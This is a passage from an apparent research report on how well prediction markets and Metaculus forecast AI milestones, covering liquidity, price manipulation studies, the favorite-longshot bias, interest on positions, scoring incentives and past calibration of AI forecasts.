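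In *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, Dubach (2026) measured spreads and depth in 600 Polymarket markets in early 2026. The median spread was 4% of the price (about 2 cents) in markets priced between 40 and 60 cents, and 18% (less than 2 cents) in markets priced below 10 cents. The best offers held only about 14% of the depth at the ten best price levels, so a large order would usually have to be filled partly at worse prices.

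Trading volume is only a rough guide to market depth. In Dubach's data, a market with ten times the volume of another had about 2.6 times the depth, after accounting for subject, price and market age. Some volume also isn't real trading. In the median market, at least 1% of trades looked like someone trading with themselves or immediately reversing a trade with the same partner, and in the worst market the share was 22%.

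On Manifold, the cost of moving a price follows from the market maker's formula. If it holds y Yes shares and n No shares, and L = √(y × n), then moving the probability from p to q by buying Yes costs:

L × [√(q/(1 − q)) − √(p/(1 − p))]

When a Manifold market's pool holds 100 YES and 100 NO shares, raising the forecast from 50% to 55% costs about 11 mana. With 1,000 of each, it costs about 106 mana.

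In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) tested whether other traders undo deliberate price moves. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they picked 817 Manifold markets with at least 10 traders each, many of them about AI. They bought Yes in a random third until the price rose by 5 points, bought No in another third until it fell by 5 points, and left the rest alone. They skipped any market where this would have cost more than 200 mana, then worth $2.

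Their trades contained no information, so well-informed traders should have reversed them. Right after the trades, the first two groups were about 10 points apart. The gap was still 7.5 points after a week and 6.9 after a month. After 60 days it was 5.9 points in the markets that had not yet resolved.

Prices recovered more slowly in markets with fewer traders. After a week, they had moved 17% of the way back in markets with fewer traders than the median, and 33% in the others. They had moved 47% of the way back in markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, compared with 23% elsewhere, perhaps because traders had another forecast to check. Both differences were only borderline statistically significant. Rasooly and Rozzi also couldn't assign traders or Metaculus questions at random, so some other feature of these markets may explain the differences.

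Rasooly and Rozzi could still distort prices when traders used real money. In a follow-up with 110 Manifold markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars, they moved prices by 4 points, at an average cost of about $16. Prices may have recovered somewhat faster, but part of the effect remained after six days, the last point with data for the full sample.

These trades went in random directions, so across many markets they added noise. But if AI enthusiasts mostly buy Yes, the same slow correction would leave prices too high. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026), a study of how prediction markets overestimate people's success at their own goals, argues that a distortion can persist when few informed traders trade against it.

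*Crowd Prediction Systems* finds that automated market makers were more accurate than order books, especially on questions with little activity. An automated market maker always offers to trade, so one informed person can correct the price even if nobody else is trading. In an order book, that person has to wait for someone to take the other side of the trade.

### How much trading AI markets attract

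The monthly markets on the best AI model, which settle on the Arena leaderboard, are among the larger AI markets. DeFi Rate lists their volumes from August 2025 to October 2026. The table compares some of those months with three much smaller AI markets:

| Market | Traders | Volume |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, best AI model, December 2025 | – | $36.3 million |
| Polymarket, best AI model, June 2026 | – | $22.3 million |
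| Polymarket, best AI model, October 2026 | – | $4.2 million |
| Kalshi, best AI model, February 2026 | – | $3.2 million |
| Kalshi, best AI model, October 2026 | – | $97,000 |
| Kalshi, best AI model, June 2026 | – | $56,000 |
| Arena score of Google's next Gemini model | 77 | $21,000 |
| Manifold, copy of the Metaculus "general AI" question | 23 | Play money |
| Manifold, whether that question is too weak | 7 | Play money |

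In June 2026, Polymarket's market on the best AI model had 400 times the volume of Kalshi's, according to DeFi Rate. The true ratio is uncertain because DeFi Rate counts each Kalshi contract at its full value of one dollar, whatever the trader paid for it, but uses Polymarket's own total for Polymarket. A journalist who quotes "the prediction markets" on this question could be quoting either market.

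The data site Struct showed 242 transactions and $8,190 in liquidity for the Gemini market. The 25 latest entries had a median value of $1.75, and one $224 purchase made up almost two-thirds of their total value. Somebody bought about $1 of Yes shares at 87 cents, and within about an hour somebody else sold $4.46 worth at 82.4 cents. The forecast implied by the last traded price fell by almost five points only because two people made very small trades on opposite sides of the spread.

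Higher trading volume doesn't always go with better accuracy. An analysis of thousands of Kalshi and Polymarket markets from January 2024 to March 2026, published in the magazine Asterisk (2026), found that it did in markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample. In shorter markets the relationship wasn't statistically significant. The analysis suggests that entertaining topics attract a lot of uninformed money, or that a few people betting thousands of dollars each account for much of the volume. If AI markets follow the same pattern, volume should be a better sign of accuracy for a market on next year's benchmark scores than for one on this month's best model.

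### Whether skilled traders turn up

Roberto Gómez-Cram and three co-authors studied which traders make Polymarket accurate, using $13.76 billion of trades by 1.72 million accounts from 2023 to 2025. Digital Today reports that they classed 3.14% of the accounts as "skilled winners". According to The Jerusalem Post, these traders and the market makers made up less than 3.5% of accounts but earned over 30% of the profits. The skilled winners' trades predicted later prices and final outcomes, and prices came closer to the outcome when these traders accounted for a larger share of trading.

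To separate skill from luck, one study compared traders' profits with 10,000 simulations in which the outcomes of their bets were random. Only 12% of the biggest winners beat this benchmark. About 60% of the "lucky winners" lost money on a separate set of events. Of the accounts that qualified as skilled in one sample, 44% qualified again in another, compared with about 10% in a similar test of mutual funds. Gomez-Cram writes in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that most traders supply volume without improving accuracy.

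If this is right, prices in a market without skilled traders can change often and still be uninformative. If skilled traders chose markets at random, a market with 77 traders would have two or three skilled ones on average, and none about 9% of the time. A market with 20 traders would have none slightly more than half the time.

But skilled traders go where they can make money, so small markets probably attract even fewer. In the order book above, a trader who correctly thinks the chance is 60% can buy 500 shares for $241. They are worth $300 on average, so correcting a 20-point error earns an expected profit of $59. If reading the resolution criteria and the latest papers takes three hours, the trader can expect to earn less than $20 an hour, with a 40% chance of losing the $241. With 50 times as many shares for sale at each price, the expected profit for the same work would be $2,950.

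Skilled traders, like insiders, need casual traders to bet against. But *The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds* points out that casual traders can also push prices away from the best estimate, so a small market without them might be more accurate.

Another study casts some doubt on how stable this skilled group is. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues analyzed 588 million Polymarket trades and found that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the profits. But performance persisted only modestly from month to month, and they warn that even this persistence may reflect how the sample was selected rather than skill. Both studies find that a few accounts take much of the profit, but they differ on how confidently anyone can identify those accounts in advance.

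Frequent traders can still lose money. Pew Research Center looked at Polymarket users who made at least 1,000 trades in six weeks and found that the typical one lost around $140.

Active traders can still keep a skewed crowd from distorting the price. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) analyzes Kalshi's markets on the 2024 US election, where 86% of traders were male and half were under 30. Traders' locations correlated with the side they bet on, but not among people with more than 100 trades, who accounted for most of the volume. Prices showed no bias from the crowd's political preferences. On PredictIt in 2016, where traders could put at most $850 into a contract, their positions followed their registered party more closely.

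In an AI market with heavy trading, other traders might be able to offset enthusiasts' bias by betting against them. When there is little trading, nobody can make a large profit by betting against the crowd, so the market resembles PredictIt even if it doesn't formally limit bets. Metaculus also lacks this way of correcting bias, because forecasters who are sure that the crowd is wrong can't pay to give their forecasts more weight.

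### Larger trades at less accurate prices

Someone who risks a lot of money might be expected to know more, so prices in large trades should be better forecasts. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, found no such advantage in most subjects on Kalshi, and the opposite in politics. Le measured this with the recalibration slope, a fitted number that is above 1 when prices sit too close to 50% and below 1 when they sit too far from it:

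| Contracts in the trade | Slope, politics | Slope, sports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.19 | 1.00 |
| 2–10 | 1.22 | 1.01 |
| 11–100 | 1.37 | 1.01 |
| More than 100 | 1.74 | 1.01 |

The slope multiplies the logarithm of the odds. So if there is no other bias, political events that traded at 70 cents happened about 73% of the time when the trade was for a single contract and about 81% of the time when it was for more than 100. Prices for cryptocurrency, finance, weather and entertainment showed no similar pattern.

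The pattern doesn't seem to come from large bets on distant elections. Large political trades took place a median of 213 hours before resolution, compared with 862 hours for single-contract ones, and the pattern appeared at every time horizon. But Le doesn't know what causes it. On Polymarket the gap was smaller, and it fell within the margin of uncertainty once Le accounted for correlation between trades in the same market. The result is a reason not to treat one large bet as evidence that a price is right, but it doesn't show that large bets make prices worse.

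Neither Le's categories nor Dubach's include AI or technology. Rasooly and Rozzi moved prices in many AI markets but don't report those results separately. No study has measured how the accuracy of AI markets varies with their spread, depth or number of traders. Nor has any study measured what share of their traders are skilled, or whether larger trades take place at better prices.

Manifold could test whether more liquidity makes forecasts more accurate by adding liquidity to a random half of its new AI markets, then comparing the two groups' Brier scores a month before resolution. If scores vary by about 0.2 from one market to the next, Manifold would need about 3,000 markets to reliably detect an improvement of 0.02.

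## How markets misprice distant and unlikely milestones

A busy market can still show a misleading price, because traders want the best return and correcting a wrong price isn't always profitable. At racetracks, bets on outsiders have long lost more per dollar than bets on favorites. This is the favorite-longshot bias, in which markets overprice unlikely outcomes and underprice likely ones. In an AI market, it would make a far-fetched milestone look more likely than it is and an almost certain one look less likely than it is.

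### What longshots return on Polymarket

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, looked for the bias in the same 588 million Polymarket trades that Akey and colleagues had studied. They counted purchases below 10 cents as longshots and purchases at 90 cents or more as favorites. They then calculated what each purchase would have returned if the buyer had kept the shares until the market resolved. One of the dataset's categories is "Tech":

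| Tech markets | Longshot return | 95% interval | Favorite return | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each market counts equally | −20.7% | −35.7% to −5.6% | +0.8% | +0.5% to +1.2% |
| Each dollar counts equally | −18.9% | −42.3% to +4.5% | +0.8% | +0.2% to +1.5% |

A small forecast error can cause a large percentage loss. If a share costs 5 cents and has a 4% chance of paying a dollar, its buyer loses 20% on average, even though the price is only one percentage point too high. That error hardly matters to someone who just wants to know whether the milestone is likely.

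Average returns can be negative even when prices are too low on average. Suppose one share costs 1 cent and has a 0.5% chance of paying $1, and another costs 9 cents and has a 10% chance. The first loses 50% on average and the second gains 11%, so the average return is about −19%, even though the average price of 5 cents is below the average chance of 5.25%. Similarly, across all of Polymarket's categories, longshots lost 6.3% with each market counted equally, yet they paid out slightly more often than their prices implied.

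When each dollar counts equally, the interval for the return on Tech longshots includes zero, so that loss could be bad luck. Longshot returns depend on a few wins. Someone who buys 100 different shares at 2 cents each loses half her money if one pays out, breaks even if two do and gains 50% if three do. The result is even less certain if most of the money is in a few events.

Weighting can also change the sign of the average return on longshots. Polymarket groups related markets into events. For example, the question of which company will have the best AI model is one event, with a separate market for each company. Suppose one event has ten markets, and traders spend a total of $900 on longshots that lose 20% in each market. Two other events have one market each, and traders spend $50 in each on longshots that gain 40%. The average return is −10% per market, −14% per dollar and +20% per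 event.

Polymarket's real data show the same reversal. Across all categories, longshots lost an average of 6.3% when each market counted equally and 19.3% when weighted by dollars, but gained 4.1% when each event counted equally. Longshot returns tended to be worse in events with many markets and in events that attracted the most longshot money. The comparison between categories doesn't include a per-event result, so the Tech loss might shrink or disappear if each event counted once. Tech had 4,308 markets in 1,016 events, and one event contained 47 of them.

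The per-market result is the most useful for someone looking up a single Tech price, but it may not hold for AI. The "Tech" label covers technology in general, and Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe don't report AI markets separately. Their data also include returns only from markets that had resolved by March 2026, so the sample can't show how traders price a milestone due in 2030.

### Rival explanations

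One explanation for the bias is that people overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones. If so, the errors should be largest at the two ends of the scale, but Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found the largest errors in the middle. Shares priced just above 35 cents paid out about 6 percentage points less often than their prices implied, and shares priced just above 60 cents about 7 points more often. The errors for longshots were all about half a point or less, but this is weaker evidence against the explanation than it seems, because a 2-cent share can't be overpriced by more than 2 points.

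Another explanation is that some people enjoy long odds, as lottery players do, and accept poor returns for a small chance of a large win. The tenth of Polymarket accounts with the strongest habit of buying longshots made 26.6% of the next month's longshot purchases, measured in dollars. They lost 22% on those purchases, compared with 20% for everyone else. So the losses don't come mainly from a small group of enthusiasts, though occasional buyers may enjoy long odds too.

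Trading costs may also contribute, since paying one cent more for a 5-cent share raises its cost by a fifth. With each market counted equally, longshot buyers who accepted a seller's offer lost 31%, while those who posted their own offer and waited lost 3.5%. With each dollar counted equally, the losses were much closer, at 22% and 18%. If trading costs explain part of the loss, the midpoint between the best buy and sell offers should be a better forecast than the price of the last purchase.

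Longshot sellers might also know more than buyers, or prices might reflect the views of the most optimistic traders, who are the most willing to buy. We can't test either idea with the Polymarket data, because they don't include what anyone knew or believed.

Human nature alone can't explain the bias. If people always misjudged small probabilities in the same way, the bias should also appear in sports, but bets on longshots there made money on average under both of the main weightings.

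### The cost of locked-up money

Prices can also stay wrong when informed traders make no mistakes. Suppose an AI milestone has a 2% chance of happening within three years, and traders can earn 5% a year elsewhere. A No share has a 98% chance of paying a dollar, but only after three years, so it is worth 0.98 / 1.05³ today, or about 85 cents. If Yes trades at 15 cents, No costs 85 cents. A trader who knows that the true chance is 2% would do no better by buying No than by investing elsewhere, so she has no reason to correct the price of Yes, even though a Yes share is worth less than 2 cents.

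The same calculation gives a range of Yes prices at which informed traders have no reason to buy either side:

| True chance | Lowest such price | Highest such price |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.7 cents | 15.3 cents |
| 50% | 43.2 cents | 56.8 cents |
| 98% | 84.7 cents | 98.3 cents |

Each range is about 14 cents wide, and nearly all of it lies above the true chance for an unlikely milestone and below it for a likely one. Locked-up money therefore lets prices settle too close to 50%, which looks like the favorite-longshot bias. In a series of markets on the same milestone, prices would tend to be too high for early deadlines and too low for late ones. The date at which prices cross 50% would be least affected.

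The overpricing fades as the deadline approaches. If the true chance stays at 2%, the highest Yes price that can persist falls from about 15 cents with three years left to 11 cents with two years left and 7 cents with one. Someone watching the price might think traders were losing confidence in AI, when the price was falling only because less time remained.

*When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) describes a Polymarket market on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. For months, No shares cost about 96 cents. That price more plausibly reflected the return of about 4% that traders wanted for tying up their money for most of a year than a belief that the Second Coming had a 4% chance of happening.

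To measure this discount, Gebele and Matthes modeled the price of a share as its probability multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the time until settlement grows. They looked for Polymarket shares that had stayed at 90 cents or more for at least a week, and used the highest prices at each length of time until settlement as the price of a nearly certain outcome. These prices implied average returns of 3% to 7% a year, depending on how strictly they defined "highest".

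They then checked how much of the long-term mispricing the discount explained. Among shares priced at 90 cents or more, the gap between payout rate and price grew by 1.7 points for every 100 days of waiting. Adjusting for the discount reduced that growth by 48% to 88%.

The higher figure may be an overestimate. If traders had some real doubt about these outcomes, the method would count the effect of that doubt as part of the discount for waiting. Gebele and Matthes also left out markets whose prices later reversed sharply, so the remaining shares look safer than traders could have known at the time. Even by the lowest estimate, though, the wait accounts for almost half of the pattern.

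The 0.8% gain on Tech favorites may also be partly a reward for waiting. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe didn't adjust returns for time, and 0.8% in two months amounts to about 5% a year.

Estimates of the total effect vary widely. In 2013, Page and Clemen studied Intrade, an older exchange, and found biases of 4.7 to 10.9 points at prices of 20 and 80 cents in markets with more than 100 days left (recounted in Maresca, 2026, *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*). But people also know less about distant events, so it is hard to separate the cost of waiting from ordinary ignorance in real markets.

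Maresca avoided this problem by simulating markets with AI traders. In each session, ten copies of GPT-5.2 each received $10,000 and some evidence about an event whose true chance was 5% or 95%. They could trade on the event or put their money in safe or risky investments. The evidence was equally good whether the event was four days or two years away. The longer wait increased the pricing error by only 0.72 points, whereas an economic model had predicted an increase of about 6 points.

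The simulation may understate the effect on real platforms, because all its traders had good evidence and none kept buying Yes out of excitement about AI. Excited traders can push a price too high, and it can stay there because betting against it locks up money.

### When traders can get their money back early

Some Polymarket events let traders take out part of their money before the outcome is known. Suppose exactly one of companies A, B and C will be the first to reach a milestone. A trader who holds one No share on A and one on B will receive one dollar if A or B is first, and two dollars if C is first. Her two shares are therefore worth the same as one dollar plus a Yes share on C. Polymarket lets her exchange the No shares for the dollar and the Yes share, so she gets the dollar immediately and waits for the result only on the Yes share.

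Traders discount No shares because they have to wait for the payout, but the discount shrinks when a market has many outcomes and lets traders convert No shares into cash. Suppose a market covers six companies, five of which have almost no chance. One No share on each of those five converts into four dollars and a nearly certain Yes share on the sixth. At 5% a year for three years, waiting reduces the value of that Yes share by about 14 cents, which is less than 3 cents per No share. A market on which company will reach a milestone first may therefore have more accurate longshot prices than a simple yes/no market with the same deadline.

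As expected, Gebele and Matthes found that near-certain shares traded closer to a dollar in events with this feature, especially those with more outcomes. But Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that longshot buyers lost more in such events (7.8% against 5.9% elsewhere, with each market counted equally). Both findings can be true because Gebele and Matthes compared the highest prices at similar distances from settlement, while Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe averaged all longshot purchases, however long the wait. The cost of waiting seems real, but it probably isn't the main reason longshot buyers lose money.

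### Which platforms pay interest

Platforms can reduce the cost of waiting by paying interest on open positions. Kalshi pays 3.5% a year on both cash and positions. Interactive Brokers advertises 3.13% on the market value of forecast contracts. Polymarket pays 4%, but only in selected markets. Its list of 13 eligible events covers elections, political leaders and a ceasefire in Ukraine, but not AI.

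In the three-year example, interest changes the result as follows, assuming the value of the No share grows steadily toward its payout:

| Interest on the position | Value of a No share | Highest Yes price that can survive |
|---|---|---|
| None, as in AI markets missing from Polymarket's list | 84.7 cents | 15.3 cents |
| 3.13%, Interactive Brokers | 92.9 cents | 7.1 cents |
| 3.5%, Kalshi | 93.9 cents | 6.1 cents |
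| 4%, Polymarket's listed events | 95.2 cents | 4.8 cents |
| 5%, the same as elsewhere | 98.0 cents | 2.0 cents |

Interest at Kalshi's rate removes about two-thirds of the possible distortion. But Kalshi pays interest only to eligible users in the United States who keep an average balance of at least $250, and it can change the rate at any time.

The best alternative investment also differs among traders. Someone who expects 10% a year from stocks would value the No share at about 82 cents even with Kalshi's interest, so she wouldn't be tempted to buy No when Yes trades at 18 cents. Interest on a position is less dependable than interest on savings because it varies with the position's current price. In Maresca's example, a trader pays $500 for 1,000 shares, and when their price halves, she earns interest on only $250.

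In Maresca's simulation, paying interest removed about 83% of the accuracy loss caused by the longer wait and raised the share of wealth that traders put into the market from 17% to 62%. There is less evidence from real markets. Near-certain shares trade closer to a dollar on Kalshi than on Polymarket, as the theory predicts, but the two sites also differ in their users, fees and topics. Kalshi started paying interest on positions in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025, so few multi-year markets have paid interest from start to finish.

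### Correcting a price after the fact

If a market's bias is stable, an analyst can estimate it from old markets and correct new prices. The usual method is logistic recalibration:

logit(q) = a + b × logit(p)

Here p is the market price, q is the corrected probability, and logit(x) is the natural logarithm of the odds, x / (1 − x). The intercept a moves all forecasts up or down, and the recalibration slope b moves them away from 50% when it is above 1.

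Le fitted this formula to Kalshi trades up to the end of 2025, by topic and by time left until the market closed. The last column uses the slopes from the column before it to correct a price of 10 cents, with a set to zero:

| Topic | Under 1 hour | 12–24 hours | 1 week to 1 month | Over 1 month | 10 cents becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.73 | 2.2% |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.24 | 1.74 | 2.1% |
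| Weather | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.37 | 4.7% |
| Crypto | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.09 | 1.36 | 4.8% |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.42 | 1.20 | 6.7% |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.89 | 1.11 | 0.96 | 10.8% |

For politics, a price of 10 cents converts to a probability of 2.2%. The price means odds of 1 to 9, whose logarithm is −2.20. Multiplying by 1.73 gives −3.80, which converts back to odds of e^−3.80, or about 0.022, and so to a probability of 2.2%. If the intercept a were 0.5 instead of zero, the probability would be 3.6%.

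On Polymarket, Le found an average slope of 1.45 for politics and 1.06 for both sports and crypto, excluding the last three hours because their trade times were unreliable. A separate study of 188,509 Polymarket markets, *The Price is (Almost) Right* (2026), found an overall slope of 1.112. It also found that prices were too close to 50% in every topic, and more so when the outcome was further away.

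In the last column of the table, the same 10-cent price becomes 2% if AI markets behave like political markets and 11% if they behave like entertainment markets, so the political slope is not a safe default for AI. Le's topics don't include AI, and when Le tried to predict one topic's slopes from the others, the predictions were poor.

Slopes vary even within politics. They ranged from 1.53 to 2.87 for Electoral College markets, depending on the time left, and from 0.54 to 1.64 for Trump administration markets. Le suggests that strong convictions on both sides may keep political prices near 50%. Some AI questions, such as whether AGI will arrive by 2030, also divide people with strong convictions, but a market on next month's leaderboard may have more in common with a sports market.

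The slopes are also of little use for very distant or unlikely milestones. Le's last time category combines contracts with five weeks left and contracts with two years left. Le also dropped all trades below 5 cents or above 95 cents, so applying the slopes to a 2-cent AI market extrapolates beyond the data. If part of the earlier bias came from locked-up money, a slope estimated before a platform paid interest would correct too much afterward.

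The bias can change direction even within one topic. Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite–Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, studied 2,189 events on daily high temperatures in ten cities. One to two days ahead, longshots were slightly overpriced, as usual. But six hours before the day's peak, shares priced between 75 and 95 cents paid out about 10 percentage points less often than their prices implied. They fitted a flexible correction to earlier markets and tested it on markets from July 2026, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

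A poorly calibrated market can still be informative. Of the six topics Le studied, politics had the worst-calibrated prices, but those prices best separated events that happened from events that didn't. Prices of 10 and 30 cents on two AI milestones may therefore be a useful guide to which is more likely, even if neither price is the right probability.

### Points that come late or never

Play money has a similar problem. A Manifold trader who puts mana into a three-year market can't use it elsewhere, unless the site lets her borrow against her position. If she usually makes 20% a year in short markets, a No share with a 98% chance of paying one mana would be worth only 0.57 mana to her. The Yes price might therefore stay at 43%, at least if other informed traders had equally good alternatives.

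Metaculus avoids this mispricing because forecasters don't stake anything. When a yes/no question resolves on a fixed day, waiting reduces the value of every possible score by the same proportion, so forecasters still do best by reporting the probability they believe. But the delay weakens their incentive to work on the forecast, because they will learn more from a question that resolves next month than from one that may stay open for decades.

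Questions that resolve as soon as the milestone happens create a different problem. Forecasters receive points for early outcomes sooner, which gives them a reason to overstate the chance of an early date. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in 2028 or 2048, and values points 5% less for each year she has to wait. Points in 2048 are worth 36% as much to her as points in 2028. Under the log score, her best answer for 2028 is 1 / (1 + 0.36), or about 74%, instead of 50%. If she expects the site to have closed by 2048, her best answer for 2028 is 100%.

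Yes/no questions with a distant deadline have the same flaw, since a Yes forecast can earn its points years before a No forecast can. Both kinds of question reward forecasts that place the milestone too early. Many forecasters may still report what they believe, since Metaculus points are mostly a matter of pride. But the log score guarantees honest answers only from people who value points equally no matter when they receive them.

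### Rewards that a "yes" would make worthless

Nobody can collect points or money on a question about human extinction if the answer is Yes. A forecaster who cares only about the reward should therefore forecast as close to 0% as the site allows, whatever she believes. In a real-money market, a Yes share would be worth nothing except to someone who hoped to sell it before extinction, so a low price gives almost no information about the risk.

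Forecasters who care only about their reward would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at zero, since they couldn't collect if it happened. The Metaculus forecast was 2 to 2.5%, so forecasters with at least half the weight weren't doing this, but a minority who did would have pulled the median down. Bets between people who disagree have the same problem unless the person who expects survival pays first and gets the money back with interest later.

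Less extreme outcomes can also change what a reward is worth. Suppose a trader gives AGI a 30% chance by some date but thinks it would make everyone so rich that a dollar would matter only half as much to her. She would then buy a Yes share only for less than (0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7), or about 18 cents. A programmer who also gives AGI a 30% chance but expects it to take her job might value a dollar twice as much if that happened, and would pay up to 46 cents for the same share as a kind of insurance. The net effect on an AGI market depends on which kind of trader is more common.

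### Ranges that end too soon

On date questions, the range of possible answers can bias the result even if forecasters are honest. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance of arriving between the start of 2027 and the end of 2046, spread evenly, and a 40% chance of arriving later or never. Her median is late summer 2043. If the question doesn't allow answers after 2046, she has to fit all her probability into those 20 years. If she scales up her curve evenly, her median moves to the start of 2037, more than six years earlier.

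On Metaculus, an open-ended range lets forecasters put probability beyond the last date shown, so the median is still correct for a forecaster who puts 40% there. But the score treats all later dates as one outcome, so she has no reason to say whether she expects the milestone in 2050, in 2150 or never. If more than half of the crowd's probability lies beyond the range, the site can only report that the median falls after the last date shown.

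Questions about scores or revenue have the same problem at the top of their range. If a question about an AI company's revenue doesn't allow answers above $50 billion, people who expect $80 billion have to answer $50 billion or less. Cutting off high numbers makes AI progress look slower than the crowd expects, which is the opposite of what happens when late dates are cut off.

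## What the scored forecasts show

Question wording, self-selection and badly designed rewards can each push a forecast up or down, and the only way to measure their net effect is to compare old forecasts with what happened. Reviewers have done this for Metaculus questions, one large open survey, and panels of experts and superforecasters. Most of the Metaculus scores date from before mid-2023, while many of the others come from 2025 and 2026, so a difference between them may reflect the period rather than who was forecasting.

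### Early scores on Metaculus

Between December 2018 and December 2019, Metaculus and the AI Index, a project that tracks AI progress, ran a tournament with 100 questions and about 2,700 predictions. According to *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), a workshop report, the crowd's average Brier score was 0.146. Many questions were still open at that point, so the score covers only those that settled quickly. It also doesn't show whether the crowd expected too much progress or too little.

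A review from July 2021 looked at the direction of the errors. For each resolved AI question on Metaculus, it took the crowd's forecast a quarter of the way through the question's life. In 41 yes/no questions about whether some development would happen by a deadline, usually a few months away, the forecasts implied that about 17 would happen, but only 11 did. If the crowd were calibrated and the questions independent, 11 or fewer would happen about 2.5% of the time.

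The crowd's Brier score on the yes/no questions was 0.203, almost exactly the score expected if its forecasts were perfectly calibrated. The forecasts were too high overall, but the crowd was good at telling likely developments from unlikely ones, which offset the effect on the score. In hindsight, lowering every forecast by 16 percentage points would have improved the score to about 0.18.

The other questions didn't show the same lean. Of 16 numeric questions, progress was faster than the crowd forecast on eight and slower on eight. But only two results fell within the middle half of the crowd's probability distribution, when about eight should have, so the crowd was much too confident.

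Of the seven date questions that had resolved, six did so earlier than the crowd's median. This seemed to show the opposite error, but the sample was skewed toward early resolutions because questions that would resolve late were still open. The review therefore also checked the open questions. The crowd had given five date questions at least a 75% chance of resolving by the time of the review, and only two had. Overall, the review found weak evidence that Metaculus users expected AI developments too soon. Some milestones were missed because nobody had tried to reach them, or because researchers had met the technical requirement but hadn't submitted the result to a journal, which the question also required.

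In March 2023, a critic argued that the crowd's AI forecasts were close to random. The crowd's Brier score was 0.237 on AI yes/no questions, compared with 0.126 across all subjects. About 36.5% of the AI questions had resolved Yes, and forecasting 36.5% on every question would have scored 0.232. That is a demanding standard, because nobody could have known the share in advance.

Metaculus replied that the critic had used only a small subset of its AI questions. It scored 152 of them, using two measures. For yes/no questions it used the Brier score. For dates and quantities it used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which treats a forecast curve as a long series of yes/no forecasts ("Will the answer be at most x?") and averages their Brier scores. Lower is better on both:

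| | 64 yes/no questions (Brier) | 88 date and number questions (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction (since retired) | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Know-nothing forecast | 0.25 | 0.172 |

Metaculus also simulated the outcomes of the yes/no questions, assuming the crowd was perfectly calibrated. The simulated crowd scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, so the score isn't evidence of poor calibration.

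The reply shows that the crowd knew something about AI, especially on numeric questions. Metaculus pooled its scores for questions about benchmarks, export bans, company strategy and the popularity of research fields, so the reply doesn't show which way the crowd erred.

### The AI progress tournament

Open Philanthropy (2023) analyzed the 69 resolved questions from the Metaculus tournament it had commissioned, separating them by type. For each question, it found where the true value fell on the forecast curve. A value at the 90th percentile, for example, means that the forecast gave a 90% chance to a lower value. If forecasts are unbiased and calibrated, the true values should be spread evenly across the percentiles.

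Across all 69 questions, they were. But the even spread came from errors that canceled out:

| Type of question | Direction of error |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Forecasts too low |
| Computing power | Forecasts too high |
| Number of papers in a research field | Forecasts too high |
| Economic indicators, such as the value of tech companies | Slightly too high, but within the range of chance |

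The difference between benchmarks and the other question types was unlikely to be due to chance, though it was less clear for the economic questions. Someone who checked only the pooled result would have called the forecasts unbiased and missed errors on three of the four types.

The analysis gives reasons for caution about concluding that AI improves faster than expected on tests while its effects on the world lag behind. Several computing questions concerned the TOP500 list of supercomputers, most of which run scientific simulations and have little to do with AI. The number of new papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of a field. Forecasts that were too high on these questions are therefore weak evidence that people expected too much of AI. When the crowd's forecast was too high, it was usually far too high, with the result falling below the crowd's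 10th percentile more often than between the 10th percentile and the median.

About 70% of the forecasts beat a flat curve, which scores 0. The average log score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numeric questions on Metaculus. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI forecasts, because many of the AI questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is rare on Metaculus. But scores within the tournament didn't measurably worsen as that gap grew, so it may not be the main reason for the poor result.

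Forecasts by top Metaculus users and AI safety experts on a smaller set of Metaculus questions, from late 2019 and early 2020, did better. Their average log score on 11 numeric questions was 1.77. The forecasts showed no bias on those questions or on the 23 yes/no questions, but there were too few questions to separate benchmarks from the rest.

### Platforms and superforecasters on the same benchmarks

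From 2021 to 2023, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran contests that compared how well several kinds of forecaster predicted AI performance on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of competition math problems. Sarma and colleagues recount that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and that some results fell in the far upper tail of their forecasts. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself were the best calibrated, while superforecasters on Hypermind, another forecasting platform, missed by the widest margin. Machine learning researchers had improved by the second year, but superforecasters still underestimated progress.

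Most of the recent evidence comes from experts and superforecasters. If the Metaculus crowd was better calibrated than these groups on the same tests, a panel's large miss in 2026 doesn't prove that Metaculus users missed by as much.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable review of AI questions on Metaculus, Manifold or Polymarket since 2023. Results on individual Metaculus questions are mixed. The crowd expected an AI to win gold at the informatics olympiad almost ten months later than one did, but it gave only an 18% chance that a language model would solve 40% of FrontierMath by the question's deadline, and none did.

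### An open survey for 2025

AI Digest's survey of readers, most of whom expected very rapid progress, asked for values at the end of 2025. Epoch AI lists the forecasts and results:

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning tasks (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, real programming problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
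| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
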